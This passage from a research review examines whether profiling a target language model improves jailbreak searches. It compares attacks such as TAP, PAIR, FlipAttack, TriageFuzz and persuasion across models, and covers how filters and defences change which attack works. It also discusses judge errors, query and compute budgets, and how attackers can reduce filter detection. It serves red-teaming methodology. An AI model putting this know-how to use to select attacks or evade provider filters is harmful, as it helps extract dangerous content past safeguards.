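Searches often succeed before they have had much chance to learn about the target, which is another reason to doubt the value of target knowledge. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

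All three models refused most attacks. TAP did best, succeeding on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. More than half of its successes against the two Fable models came at the first of its three steps (247 of 477 for Fable 5 and 364 of 670 for Fable 5.1). If each step had been equally likely to succeed on every request, the first would have produced about a third of them. Franco concludes that further refinement brings diminishing returns.

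This is weaker evidence than it looks. When some requests are easier than others, any search that stops at its first success will have more early successes than late ones, even if the later steps are useful. Franco also limited TAP to three steps, so the study can't show what a longer search would have found. The step counts also don't match the totals of confirmed successes elsewhere in the paper, which are 393 for Fable 5 and 685 for Fable 5.1.

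The study's other results suggest that knowing the target could help a tester choose the first attack. Franco also tried a persuasion attack that rewrites each request once and uses no feedback. It succeeded on 7.6% of requests against Fable 5.1 but only 0.4% against Fable 5. TAP's first step, which can send several prompts, succeeded on about 4.7% against Fable 5.1 and 3.2% against Fable 5. With a very small budget, a tester would do better to start with persuasion against Fable 5.1 and with TAP against Fable 5. With a larger budget, TAP is the better choice on all three models, so the tester doesn't need to know which one they are attacking.

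Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, which may explain part of the difference in persuasion's success rate, but probably not all of it. Among the prompts that the models answered, TAP's success rate was only slightly higher on Fable 5.1 (12.1%) than on Fable 5 (9.7%), while persuasion's was about 14 times as high.

### Using another model as a stand-in

Chen and colleagues argue that models refuse in such similar ways that a tester can learn about one by studying another. Their method, TriageFuzz, relies on this similarity by using a second model to guide its edits. The second model has open weights, so the tester can examine its internal states without querying the target.

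To test the similarity, they gave several models the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on its internal states to score how strongly each prompt tended towards refusal. They then compared the models' rankings of the prompts, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. At the middle layers, where the classifiers worked best, the correlations were often close to 0.90.

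Much of that agreement could come from both models separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. If half the prompts are harmful, and two models separate the two halves perfectly but rank the prompts within each half at random, the correlation is 0.75. A correlation of 0.90 then implies a correlation of about 0.6 within each half, which is still substantial but much less striking.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models on harmful prompts alone. They found the main direction in which each model's internal states spread out and measured where the prompts fell along it. The results were very similar for nearly all pairs of models. But the paper doesn't mention subtracting the average state first. Without that step, the main direction mostly reflects what all the prompts have in common, so almost any pair of models would look similar.

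Both tests concern plain requests, but a tester who wants to skip profiling needs to know whether two models are vulnerable to the same attack families. Two models can refuse exactly the same plain requests and still be vulnerable to different ways of disguising them.

The attack results are more convincing. With 25 queries per request, TriageFuzz succeeded on 84% of requests against GPT-4o and 80.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 61.5% and 28% for PAIR. It usually used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from a different developer, as a stand-in for the target. In tests on six open-weight targets, replacing Llama with a Qwen or Mistral model typically changed the success rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

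On its own, that small change could mean that the stand-ins are interchangeable or that the stand-in contributes little. Random edits did worse, which suggests that the stand-in contributes something. Together, the results indicate that a stand-in provides useful general knowledge about refusals, much like the preferences that Shukla and colleagues transferred to Gemma 3 27B.

A stand-in also can't reveal safeguards that the target's developer has added around the model. Chen and colleagues protected their targets with SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random changes to several copies of each prompt and combines the results. TriageFuzz's success rate within 25 queries fell from 94.5% to 68% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 88% to 77% on Llama 3.2 3B. A filter that detects unnatural text lowered the rate by less than 3 points. A tester has to query the target itself to find out which kind of defence is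 in place.

### Patches and large budgets

One reply from supporters of profiling is that developers can patch an attack that works on every model. The more widely an attack works, the more reason developers have to block it, and they can easily add published attacks to training data and filters.

Franco's results fit this reply. Six kinds of fixed template, all based on well-known techniques, produced 80 confirmed successes in 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 17 in the same number against Fable 5. Franco attributes these low rates to safety training. CodeAttack's results also fit. Its success rate was at least 83.5% on the five older models in *Fair ASR* but only 11% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But none of these studies tested a model before and after its developer blocked a particular attack, so newer models may just be harder to jailbreak in general, as the low Best-of-N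 scores suggest.

Patching one attack doesn't necessarily stop similar ones. ReCode reuses parts of earlier attacks, including some that do badly on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet it succeeded on at least 80% of requests against each model. Patches can also make a profile outdated, forcing the tester to probe again. Patching is therefore a reason to doubt that any one attack will keep working everywhere, but it isn't clearly a reason to prefer profiling to a regularly updated set of general attacks.

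The other reply is that large query budgets attract attention. In the *Fair ASR* tests on GPT-4o, Best-of-N used an average of 64.2 queries per request, or about 12,800 for all 200 requests, while ReNeLLM used 3.8, or about 760. A provider that looks for repeated attempts would have far more to notice with Best-of-N. This is a good argument against relying on repeated sampling without permission, but a weak one against an attack that usually works within four queries.

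Query counts also understate how much attention an attack attracts, because some prompts are more likely than others to trigger a filter. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReCode made 1,580 queries, and the provider's interface marked 40.4% of them, about 640, as filtered. Without the component that this target's filter tends to catch, it made 1,198 queries, of which 15.1%, about 180, were filtered. Removing that component therefore reduced total queries by 24% and filtered queries by 72%. The drop in filtered queries would matter most to an unauthorised tester, while a tester with permission would benefit mainly from making fewer queries overall.

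## Do models differ in ways that a few probes can detect?

Short sets of probes can detect some differences between target models, but not every difference helps a search. One target may be more susceptible than another, meaning that attacks succeed against it more often on average over all attack families. A difference in susceptibility alone doesn't tell a tester which family to try. That requires attack-target interaction, meaning that the best family differs between targets. This table uses invented success rates per query to show the difference between susceptibility and interaction.

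| Target | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 6% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| C | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

Target A is five times as susceptible as target B, but family 1 is best against both, so a tester who can't tell them apart still makes the right choice. Targets B and C are equally susceptible, but the best family differs between them. A profile that measured only average susceptibility would separate A from B but miss the difference between B and C, which is the one that affects the choice of attack.

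For a tester who uses one family per target, the most that knowing the target can add to the success rate is

V = (average over targets of each target's best rate) − (average over targets of the best single family's rate)

For A and B, V is 18% − 18%, or zero. For B and C, it is 6% − 4%, or 2 percentage points. Even a perfectly accurate profile can't be worth more than V.

### Whether the best attack changes with the target

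*LASH* (Nafi, Suya and colleagues, 2026) compares four black-box attacks on six target models, using the 100 JailbreakBench requests. The iterative attacks could use at most 160 queries per request, while FlipAttack instead rewrites each request by a fixed rule. A reply counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase and GPT-4o mini gave it a very high score.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.4 nano | Average |
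|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 31% | 68% | 17% | 51% | 53% | 24% | 40.7% |
| FlipAttack | 8% | 51% | 30% | 81% | 53% | 10% | 38.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 7% | 50% | 38% | 40% | 62% | 12% | 34.8% |
| PAIR | 1% | 18% | 49% | 40% | 56% | 1% | 27.5% |

Every attack leads on at least one of the six targets. Nafi and colleagues also compare the attacks on ten categories of harm, which makes 16 cases in all. No attack wins more than half of these. TAP wins the most, with eight (three targets and five categories). The paper gives the largest number of wins as seven in one place and eight in another, but its detailed results support eight.

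Only the differences among the six targets are relevant to profiling, because the category results average over all the targets and a tester can tell the category from the request without sending a probe. Always using TAP gives 40.7% success, while using the best of the four attacks on each target gives 52.5%, so V is 11.8 points. Choosing the best attack for each category instead would add about 5.5 points to TAP's success rate.

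About two-thirds of the variation among the 24 success rates comes from differences in how susceptible the targets are, and 5% comes from differences in the attacks' general strength. The remaining 27% comes from interactions between particular attacks and targets, though the limited number of requests probably explains less than a tenth of this 27%.

Changing how success is judged has little effect on the amount of interaction but often changes which attack leads. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success barely changes the split, but it changes the leading attack on four of the six targets and lowers V to 6.2 points. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also found that the leading attack changed with the judging procedure, although the same model was always the most susceptible. Measurements of susceptibility are therefore more reliable across judges than claims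 about which attack is best.

V also depends on the attacks available. LASH blends prompts from short runs of PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo and adjusts the blend for each request. It starts from random weights for every target. LASH averaged 74.5%, compared with 52.5% from choosing the best of the other four attacks. With LASH as a fifth option, V is only 0.3 points. Similarly, in *Fair ASR*, one method led on all five older targets.

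### Families whose members behave differently

A wider comparison gives stronger evidence of interaction between attack and model, but also shows that families can be misleading. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. Average success ranged from 9% on gpt-oss-120b to 79% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Results for individual attacks varied even more across models. One attack succeeded on 94% of requests against GPT-5.1, 100% against Qwen3-14B and none against gpt-oss-120b.

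Fang and colleagues also grouped the attacks by how they search. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts using the target's replies averaged 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that generate many candidates and keep the best. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with the first group averaging 26.8% and the second 50.9%. This looks like a pattern that a profile could exploit.

But only five of the attacks generate many candidates, and two of those are variants of one method, which scored 90% and 94% on GPT-5.1. The other three averaged about 24%, slightly below the attacks that use replies. A tester would need to know that this one method works on GPT-5.1, because a profile that recommended the whole group would often lead to a worse choice.

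Prompt format raises a similar problem. Attacks that put the request into a formal structure such as code had an average success rate of 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on gpt-oss-120b. Yet CodeAttack, which also uses code, succeeded on 83.5% of requests against gpt-oss-120b in *Fair ASR*. The two comparisons used different requests and judges, and Fang and colleagues ran each attack with its default settings, so query budgets differed too. Still, a gap this large suggests that attacks with similar descriptions can have very different success rates on the same target.

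Targets can also differ a great deal even when the same attack works best on all of them. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, TAP beat persuasion on all three models, so V is zero for those two attacks. But each model was weak on different topics. Over both attacks combined, 21.9% of attempts on exploit development succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none succeeded against either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. A profile by topic could help a tester decide which requests to try more queries on.

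In *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked 75 combinations of 15 agents and five models, where an agent is the software that lets a model use tools. The model accounted for 73.6% of the variation in attack success and the agent for 25.2%. Because they used a single reference attack, these results can't show whether different targets have different best attacks.

Two outliers also dominate the OpenART result. Claude Opus 4.8 accounts for about three-quarters of the variation between models, and an agent called Aider accounts for about the same share of the variation between agents. Aider also completed the fewest ordinary tasks, so attacks on it may have succeeded less often partly because it is less capable.

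### Predicting susceptibility from similar models

The best evidence that a few probes can measure a target comes from Helm, Liu and Yang's *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026). They sent 2,622 probes to 82 models from 24 providers, and 79 of the models gave complete enough replies to use in prediction. Most probes were the last message of a real multi-turn attack, sent alone. They counted an attack as successful if the reply was at least ten characters long and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. Scoring a sample of the replies with a judge model ranked the models in much the same order.

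The method assumes that models which reply in similar ways also have similar attack success rates. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers, with similar lists for replies of similar meaning. If μ_ij is the average list for model i on probe j, the distance between models i and k over m probes is

D(i,k) = √[ (1/m) Σ_j ‖μ_ij − μ_kj‖² ]

where the double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. If two models' replies are 0.3 apart on one probe and 0.4 apart on another, D is 0.35. The method then places all the models on an eight-dimensional map that roughly preserves these distances, and predicts a new model's success rate from the known rates of models near it.

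Helm and colleagues tested this 200 times, each time treating 50 models as known and the other 29 as new. They tried to identify the most susceptible quarter and scored the result by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A score of 1 means every highly susceptible model ranks above all the others, while random ranking would score about 0.25. With 50 probes, about 98% fewer than the full set, a combination of the map and the share of probes that succeeded scored 0.94.

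The map contributed little to the 0.94. At 50 probes, the combination gave 84% of its weight to the share of probes that succeeded, and its predictions of success rates were on average only 0.3 points closer to the truth than that share alone. The map helped more when there were very few probes, reducing the average error by about 5 points at five probes.

A much simpler method was also a strong competitor. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, gives each target a susceptibility θ_i and each probe a difficulty b_j:

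chance that probe j succeeds on target i = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − b_j))

The Rasch model gives a 50% chance of success if the susceptibility equals the difficulty, and 73% if the susceptibility is 1 higher. After fitting the difficulties on known models, the tester needs only the new model's successes and failures to estimate its susceptibility. With ten or more probes, the Rasch model beat the map alone. With five, its average error was 12.5 points, and adding the map and the observed share reduced this to 10.8.

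The Rasch model ranks the probes in the same order of difficulty for every target, so it includes no interaction between probe and target. It can do well here because the task is to predict an average. The study's main result also predicts an average, namely how susceptible a target is, and doesn't predict which attack will work. Helm and colleagues divide their probes by topic but don't compare attack families.

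When Helm and colleagues built maps from 70 probes on a single topic, harmless probes predicted success rates about as well as probes on a typical harmful topic. A tester could therefore estimate a model's susceptibility without sending anything likely to trigger a warning. But the harmless probes came from the attack benchmark, so everyday questions might work less well.

Helm and colleagues suggest that the map captures how a model responds in general, not a weakness in any one category. This makes the map convenient for measuring susceptibility, but it also gives reason to doubt that harmless probes could reveal weaknesses to specific attacks. The short test of each new model also relied on about 215,000 replies collected from other models.

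Helm and colleagues come closest to testing interaction when they match defences to models. Each defence is an example of an attack and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. They chose the best of 220 examples for each of 23 models, then gave other models the defence chosen for their nearest neighbour on the map. On 30 targets, this reduced attack success by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 for a defence chosen for another model from the same provider. When the judge model scored the replies, the advantage shrank to 0.9 points.

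Matching also had little advantage over using the single best defence example for every target. On the 15 targets that received every defence, matching by nearest neighbour reduced success by 27.6 points, and the best single example reduced it by 28.2. As scored by the judge model, both reductions were 15.0 points. Helm and colleagues could identify the best example only after testing all the alternatives, so matching still helps a defender who can't test them all. Defences from three representative models gave at least 93% of the reduction available from all 23.

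### Why a short profile is noisy

Fifty probes can be enough to find highly susceptible models but too few to find a target's best attack family, because comparing families requires dividing the probes among them. If the true success rate is near 50%, an estimate from all 50 probes has a standard error of about 7 points. With eight families, each gets about six probes, and the standard error for each family rises to about 20 points.

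Low success rates make the problem worse. In the earlier example, where the right one of eight families succeeds on 30% of queries and the others on 2%, one try per family leaves the tester guessing 61% of the time, because all eight have failed (0.7 × 0.98^7). If the tester picks at random among families with equal results, the chance of naming the right one is

0.3 × (1 − 0.98^8) / (8 × 0.02) + 0.7 × 0.98^7 / 8 = 0.280 + 0.076 = 35.6%

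The first term covers cases where the right family succeeds, allowing for ties, and the second covers lucky guesses after eight failures. The result is well below the break-even accuracy of 52% to 60%.

Probes are even less informative against a stronger target. Suppose the right family succeeds on 2% of queries and the others never succeed. Trying each family five times, for a total of 40 queries, would then identify the right one only 21% of the time.

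To be useful, probes therefore have to measure something more common than success. Suppose the tester records whether the target gives a substantive answer of any kind, and it does so on 40% of tries with the right family and 10% with each of the others. The same 40 queries now identify the right family 61% of the time. This only helps if the family that gets the most answers also succeeds most often.

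Whether a target will answer seems easier to predict than whether an attack will succeed. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, wrote 75 versions of one kind of attack for each of 80 harmful requests and sent each version to the target 20 times. For each target, they trained a small model, called a safety proxy, to compare two versions of the same request. On requests it hadn't trained on, the proxy for GPT-4o mini correctly picked the version that got long replies more often in 91.1% of comparisons, but the version with the higher attack success rate in only 69.2%. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

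Some of that gap comes from judging. A reply counted as long if it had more than 300 characters, which can be measured exactly. It counted as harmful if a judge model gave at least one "unsafe" verdict out of three, which is a noisier measure. A long reply is also only a first step, since it may contain nothing harmful.

The proxy still saved queries with prompts like those it was trained on. For a set of HarmBench requests, trying the prompts it ranked highest first cut the expected number of queries before a success on GPT-4o mini from 65.5 to 14.7. But training the proxy took about 90,000 queries to the target, so it is not a profile built from a few probes.

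The 91.1% also comes from a narrow test. Zhang and colleagues used a single kind of attack, compared only versions of the same request, and excluded pairs whose rates differed by less than 20 points. They don't report testing one target's proxy on another target, so the proxy may have learned which prompts work well in general. The study also doesn't show whether a tester could use a similar proxy to choose between attack families.

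Differences between prompts in the same family add more noise. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 36 settings of one attack on 100 requests against three models. On every model, the best setting did far better than the average setting. Repeating a single prompt from each family measures that prompt more precisely but reveals little about the rest of the family. Using several prompts per family reduces this problem but takes more queries.

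### How profiles go out of date

A profile describes one configuration at one time, and a tester can't always see when the configuration has changed. Even if a target's true success rate stays at about 50%, two independent profiles of 50 probes each can easily differ by up to 20 points by chance. The tester needs a larger difference, or more probes, before concluding that an old profile no longer applies.

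Ordinary system prompts can change a target far more than that. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks on seven open-weight models, with either no system prompt or one of five personality descriptions that didn't mention safety. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. Another attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% with one of the five descriptions.

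System prompts that assigned the model a job had similar effects. Attacks on one target succeeded 14% of the time without a system prompt. Making the model a philosophy tutor raised that rate by 50 points, and making it a performance engineer lowered it by 10. Companies routinely give their chatbots roles like these, so a profile of the model without a system prompt may not accurately predict how a product built on it will respond.

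Park and colleagues found no trait that was safe or unsafe in general. The conscientious description raised one attack's success by 56 points on Llama 2 7B, but it raised PAIR's by only 4 and AutoDAN's not at all. This is a problem for Liu and Lin's personality profiles, because their lookup table takes the link between traits and attacks from GPT-4 and applies it to other models. If that link depends on the model, a tester could measure the target's personality correctly and still pick the wrong attack.

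The largest swings warrant caution because the models are small and fairly old, and each success rate is based on about 50 requests. Park and colleagues also prepared every attack prompt against the model without a system prompt and did not revise the prompts afterwards. Their results show that particular prompts can stop or start working when the system prompt changes. A search that could revise its prompts might find others from the same family that still worked.

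New probes can detect how a system prompt changes a model's susceptibility. Helm and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 4B 100 different system prompts, and attack success ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Using 50 probes per configuration, they identified the most susceptible quarter with an AUPRC of 0.86. So a tester can deal with a new system prompt by probing again, but each round of probes uses more queries.

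Filters can change which attack works best. When Nafi and colleagues put Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter around their targets, FlipAttack's success on Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 81% to 4%, and AutoDAN-Turbo became the most successful of the four attacks, at 18%. Llama Guard 3 also changed the most successful attack on Llama 3 8B. SmoothLLM, the defence that randomly alters copies of each prompt, also changed the most successful attack on two targets, but a filter for unnatural text did not change it on any target.

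Adding a filter can also reduce the value of a profile. With Llama Guard in place, always using AutoDAN-Turbo gave 18.5% success and choosing the best of the four attacks for each target gave 20.8%, so V fell from 11.8 points to 2.3.

Developers also update their models. A tester relying on a profile of Fable 5 would have dismissed persuasion, but on Fable 5.1 it did nearly as well as TAP. TAP's success rate on child-safety topics fell from 10.2% to 5.5% between the two versions. Franco also changed the attacker model, which may explain part of both shifts. Providers withdraw old versions too. Some of the models in Helm and colleagues' study are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the probes to check the stored results.

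### What providers can hide, and who pays

Providers can make profiling harder by revealing less in each reply. They can withhold the model's reasoning and token scores, since access to these greatly reduced the number of queries that attackers needed in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments. They can also use the same short refusal for every blocked request, or return no text at all, so that the tester learns that the attempt failed but not how close it came. In Franco's study, Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to only 56.1% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1.

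When nearly all refusals look alike, a profile can make a model seem more resistant than it is. In Helm and colleagues' test, all 2,622 attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed, and the model mostly returned minimal content-filter messages. Yet TriageFuzz, which uses a second model as a stand-in for the target, succeeded on 80.5% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 25 queries. The requests and judges differed, and the safeguards around the model may have differed too. Still, the failures in the first test mainly showed that the model resisted that set of prompts. They didn't show whether it would resist a search, or which search to use.

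Uniform refusals offer limited protection because they don't hide whether the target answered. The Rasch model estimated susceptibility well from only a record of successes and failures. Davies and colleagues got past two commercial classifiers knowing only whether each prompt had been flagged, although they needed hundreds of thousands of queries. Uniform wording is more of an obstacle to testers who try to infer why the target refused, or to rank failed prompts by how close they came to succeeding.

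Bare refusals hurt honest users whom the model refuses by mistake. Someone asking about a dangerous drug interaction for a relative needs to know whether to add context, ask something narrower or look elsewhere, and a bare refusal doesn't help them decide. By contrast, the refusals that Helm and colleagues collected for their defences usually explain the reason and sometimes suggest an alternative. Those explanations can also help a tester work out what triggered the refusal, so providers can't make refusals more useful to honest users without some risk of helping testers too.

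How often uninformative refusals would leave honest users without an explanation depends on how many harmless requests the target refuses. When Helm and colleagues gave models their best defence examples, the share of harmless prompts that the models answered fell from 73% to 41%. On attacks that they hadn't used to choose the defence, attack success fell only about as much as refusals of harmless prompts rose. These figures don't measure the effect of uninformative wording, but a provider with such a defence would have many more honest users who need an explanation.

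On this evidence, removing explanations from every refusal doesn't seem worthwhile. Every honest user who was refused would lose the explanation, and testers could still measure susceptibility from which prompts the target answered. The case for removing explanations is stronger on a few very dangerous topics, where small clues could matter and fewer honest users need detailed answers. On other topics, a provider could explain an account's first few refusals and shorten later ones if the account kept sending similar requests. Most honest users would still get an explanation, but a tester trying many variations would soon learn less from each reply. A tester could avoid some of this by using several accounts, but that would cost more and increase the risk of a ban.

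## Do the reported gains hold under equal conditions?

A search that profiles its target can beat another search only because it has more queries, a stronger attacker model, a more lenient judge or better-chosen settings. To credit the profile with a gain, researchers need to keep these the same, count the probes toward the query budget, repeat the runs, and test on requests and targets that they didn't use to design the method. The reported gains from profiling range from no clear improvement to about 35 points, and few come from comparisons that meet even most of these conditions.

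### Success rate

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken many comparisons of success rates to a medical trial that judges a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. Comparing one attack's best result from 100 tries with another attack's single try is the same mistake. The target's settings also have to match. At temperature 0 a request either always works or never does, while at higher temperatures many requests work some of the time. In a test with 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature barely changed the average success of a single try, except at the highest settings. But it spread out the individual requests' chances of success, so an attack can gain more from extra tries.

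The judge can matter even more than the budget. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 requests for each model, and scored the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gives each reply a risk score. A larger Qwen3 model follows the published StrongREJECT instructions to assess whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table gives averages over the three target models.

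| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
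| Unchanged request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation came first under keyword matching and last under the Qwen3 judge, below even the unchanged request. The researchers read 50 Vicuna replies that a separate scorer had picked out, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English. Those replies contain no refusal phrase, but they don't answer the request either. The Qwen3 judge was more lenient than the classifier on DeepInception, passing 37.3% of its attempts while the classifier passed none. Nobody has checked either judge against independent human labels in this setting, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is right.

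Judging errors are especially harmful to a search that learns. If a tester used keyword matching to profile these models, translation would look like their greatest weakness, and the search would send most of its queries there. A bandit using the same matching would do likewise. In both cases, the reported success rate would rise while the search got worse at finding real jailbreaks.

Even a fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking if its error rate depends on the attack family. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real successes. Attack A really succeeds on 20% of tries, and the judge wrongly passes 2% of its failures, so A appears to succeed 19.6% of the time (0.9 × 20% + 0.02 × 80%). Attack B really succeeds on only 10% of tries, but the judge wrongly passes 20% of its failures, so B appears to succeed 27% of the time and ranks above A.

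A judge's errors add up over repeated tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed replies. Over 50 independent tries, it would report a false success on about 39.5% of requests that never succeeded. Such errors can also make a real gain look smaller, because they raise the weaker method's score more. If one method truly succeeds on 80% of requests and another on 40%, this judge would report about 88% and 64%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 24.

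The way attempts are arranged can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, a rewriting attack with five separate searches of up to five revisions each beat a single DeepInception prompt by 64% to 32%. When the researchers allowed each attack five replies, which left rewriting with a single search, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. Rewriting lost starting points as well as replies, so the change can't be attributed to the budget alone. A comparison between a profiled and an unprofiled search therefore needs to give both the same number of parallel conversations and queries.

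A fair comparison also includes sending the plain request as many times as the attack is allowed to try. When the researchers sent each unchanged request 100 times to Llama 2 at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, the Qwen3 judge found at least one success for 50% of requests. An informal reading by hand gave a figure of about 42%. None of the eight attacks exceeded 30% on Llama 2 under the same judge, though none generated more than 25 replies per request. So an attack that uses 100 queries and succeeds on half of the requests may do no better than sending the plain request 100 times.

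Both methods should use the same attacker model, since He and colleagues found that swapping it could change Rainbow Teaming's success rate by 22 points. The attacker model should also differ from the final judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the same Qwen3 model wrote the persuasion attack's prompts and judged the replies, and persuasion came first under that judge. This may be a coincidence, because PAIR also used that model to guide its search and came sixth.

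Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, PAIR's success rate on Mistral 7B after three rounds ranged from 53% to 69%, depending on which of its three published instructions the attacker model received. A new method that only matched PAIR's best setting would therefore show a 16-point gain if compared with its worst. With all three instructions, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests, but it could use up to nine queries per request instead of three.

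### Efficiency

Efficiency figures that leave out failures, like those for PAIR and JCB, can rank two methods in the wrong order. Suppose two methods each get 100 requests and up to 50 queries per request. Method A succeeds on 20 requests after 3 queries each and fails on the other 80. Method B succeeds on the same 20 requests after 3 queries each, succeeds on another 50 after 20 queries each, and fails on the other 30.

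| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average queries, successful requests only | 3.0 | 15.1 |
| Average queries, all requests | 40.6 | 25.6 |
| Total queries divided by successes | 203 | 36.6 |

Method B is at least as good as A on every request. But if the average covers only successful requests, B appears five times less efficient because it also solved harder ones. Counting each failed request as using the full query budget, as He and colleagues do, ranks the two methods correctly. Dividing the total number of queries by the number of successes does too, and that figure is probably easier to use for a tester with a fixed amount to spend.

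A profile can also make a search look more efficient than it is. If it helps the search finish easy requests sooner but steers it away from what would have worked on hard ones, the average number of queries over successful requests falls while the total number of queries rises. A useful profile can also show no improvement in that average if the extra requests it solves take many queries.

Query counts alone can understate how much computation an attack uses. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) reports an average of two external queries per successful jailbreak, but its method also does a lot of work inside the model. The paper therefore also reports the number of internal passes and the total computation, and compares the method with prompt-based attacks that get as many tries as the same computation allows.

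In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) use computation as the main measure, counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a model performs. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL operations, and they add up the operations for the target, the attacker model and the judge. They then plot the share of requests broken against the average computation used, and report how much computation an attack needs to break half of them.

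Two attacks with the same success rate can differ widely in how much computation they need. Against the base version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model not yet trained to refuse, GCG, PAIR and a set of fixed templates all succeeded on every request within ten queries. To succeed on half of the requests, GCG needed 59.3 trillion operations, PAIR 11.2 trillion and the templates 9.2 trillion. GCG needs the most computation because it runs 128 candidate prompts through the target model for every one it submits.

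The ranking of two methods can also reverse depending on whether effort is measured in queries or computation. Against a version of Tulu 3 trained on pairs of replies, with the better reply in each pair marked, PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests within ten queries and the templates on 67%. But PAIR needed about twice as much computation to succeed on half of the requests (79.9 trillion operations, against 40.9 trillion). PAIR therefore suits a tester with a strict limit on queries, while the templates might suit one who runs everything on their own machines.

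The absolute compute totals in *Risk Under Pressure* look too low. By the paper's own formula, a single call to its 8-billion-parameter judge takes about 29 trillion operations, even at the shortest average input length reported, but the total given for jailbreaking the smallest model on half of the requests is only 8.2 trillion. The broad finding that GCG uses far more compute per submitted prompt doesn't depend on these totals, but smaller differences might.

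Computation is a poor main budget for commercial targets because providers don't publish model sizes. He et al. also object that attacks using equal computation can send very different numbers of queries, and the provider notices queries. For a study of profiling, it makes more sense to fix the number of target calls and report attacker calls and computation separately.

Neither measure automatically includes work done in advance. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as using no computation. A stored profile has the same advantage if researchers start counting only when the search begins. A paper that uses a profile should count the work of building it and report how many requests that work was spread across.

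### Stability across runs, requests and targets

A method that gives stable results across random seeds may still fail on new requests or target models. Repeating a search with new seeds shows how much luck affects the outcome on the same requests and targets. Trying new requests shows whether the method works beyond the study's examples. Trying new targets shows whether it works on models the researchers haven't tested, which is the main purpose of a profile.

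In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each combination of model and attack with ten seeds. The template attack's success rate on any one model had a 95% interval of at most 2 points either way, but across nine models the rate ranged from 50% to 100%. The narrow intervals are therefore almost no help in predicting the attack's success rate on a tenth model.

They also don't fully cover new requests. With 200 requests and a success rate near 75%, a fresh set could easily change the result by several points, and by up to about 6 points in either direction if each request nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Ehghaghi and colleagues checked this by repeating their study on a second set of requests, and the models ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of at least 0.91). Results varied much more by topic. On one model, the computation needed to break half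 of the requests differed about fivefold between topics.

In LoopTrap, Xu and colleagues found an average gain of 4.5 points across eight agents, repeating each experiment ten times. The gain's standard deviation across agents was 5.4 points. Treating the eight as a random sample of agents gives a 95% interval for the average gain of roughly 0 to 9 points. More runs on the same agents would barely narrow this interval, because the standard error of the average is about σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of gains between targets and T is the number of targets.

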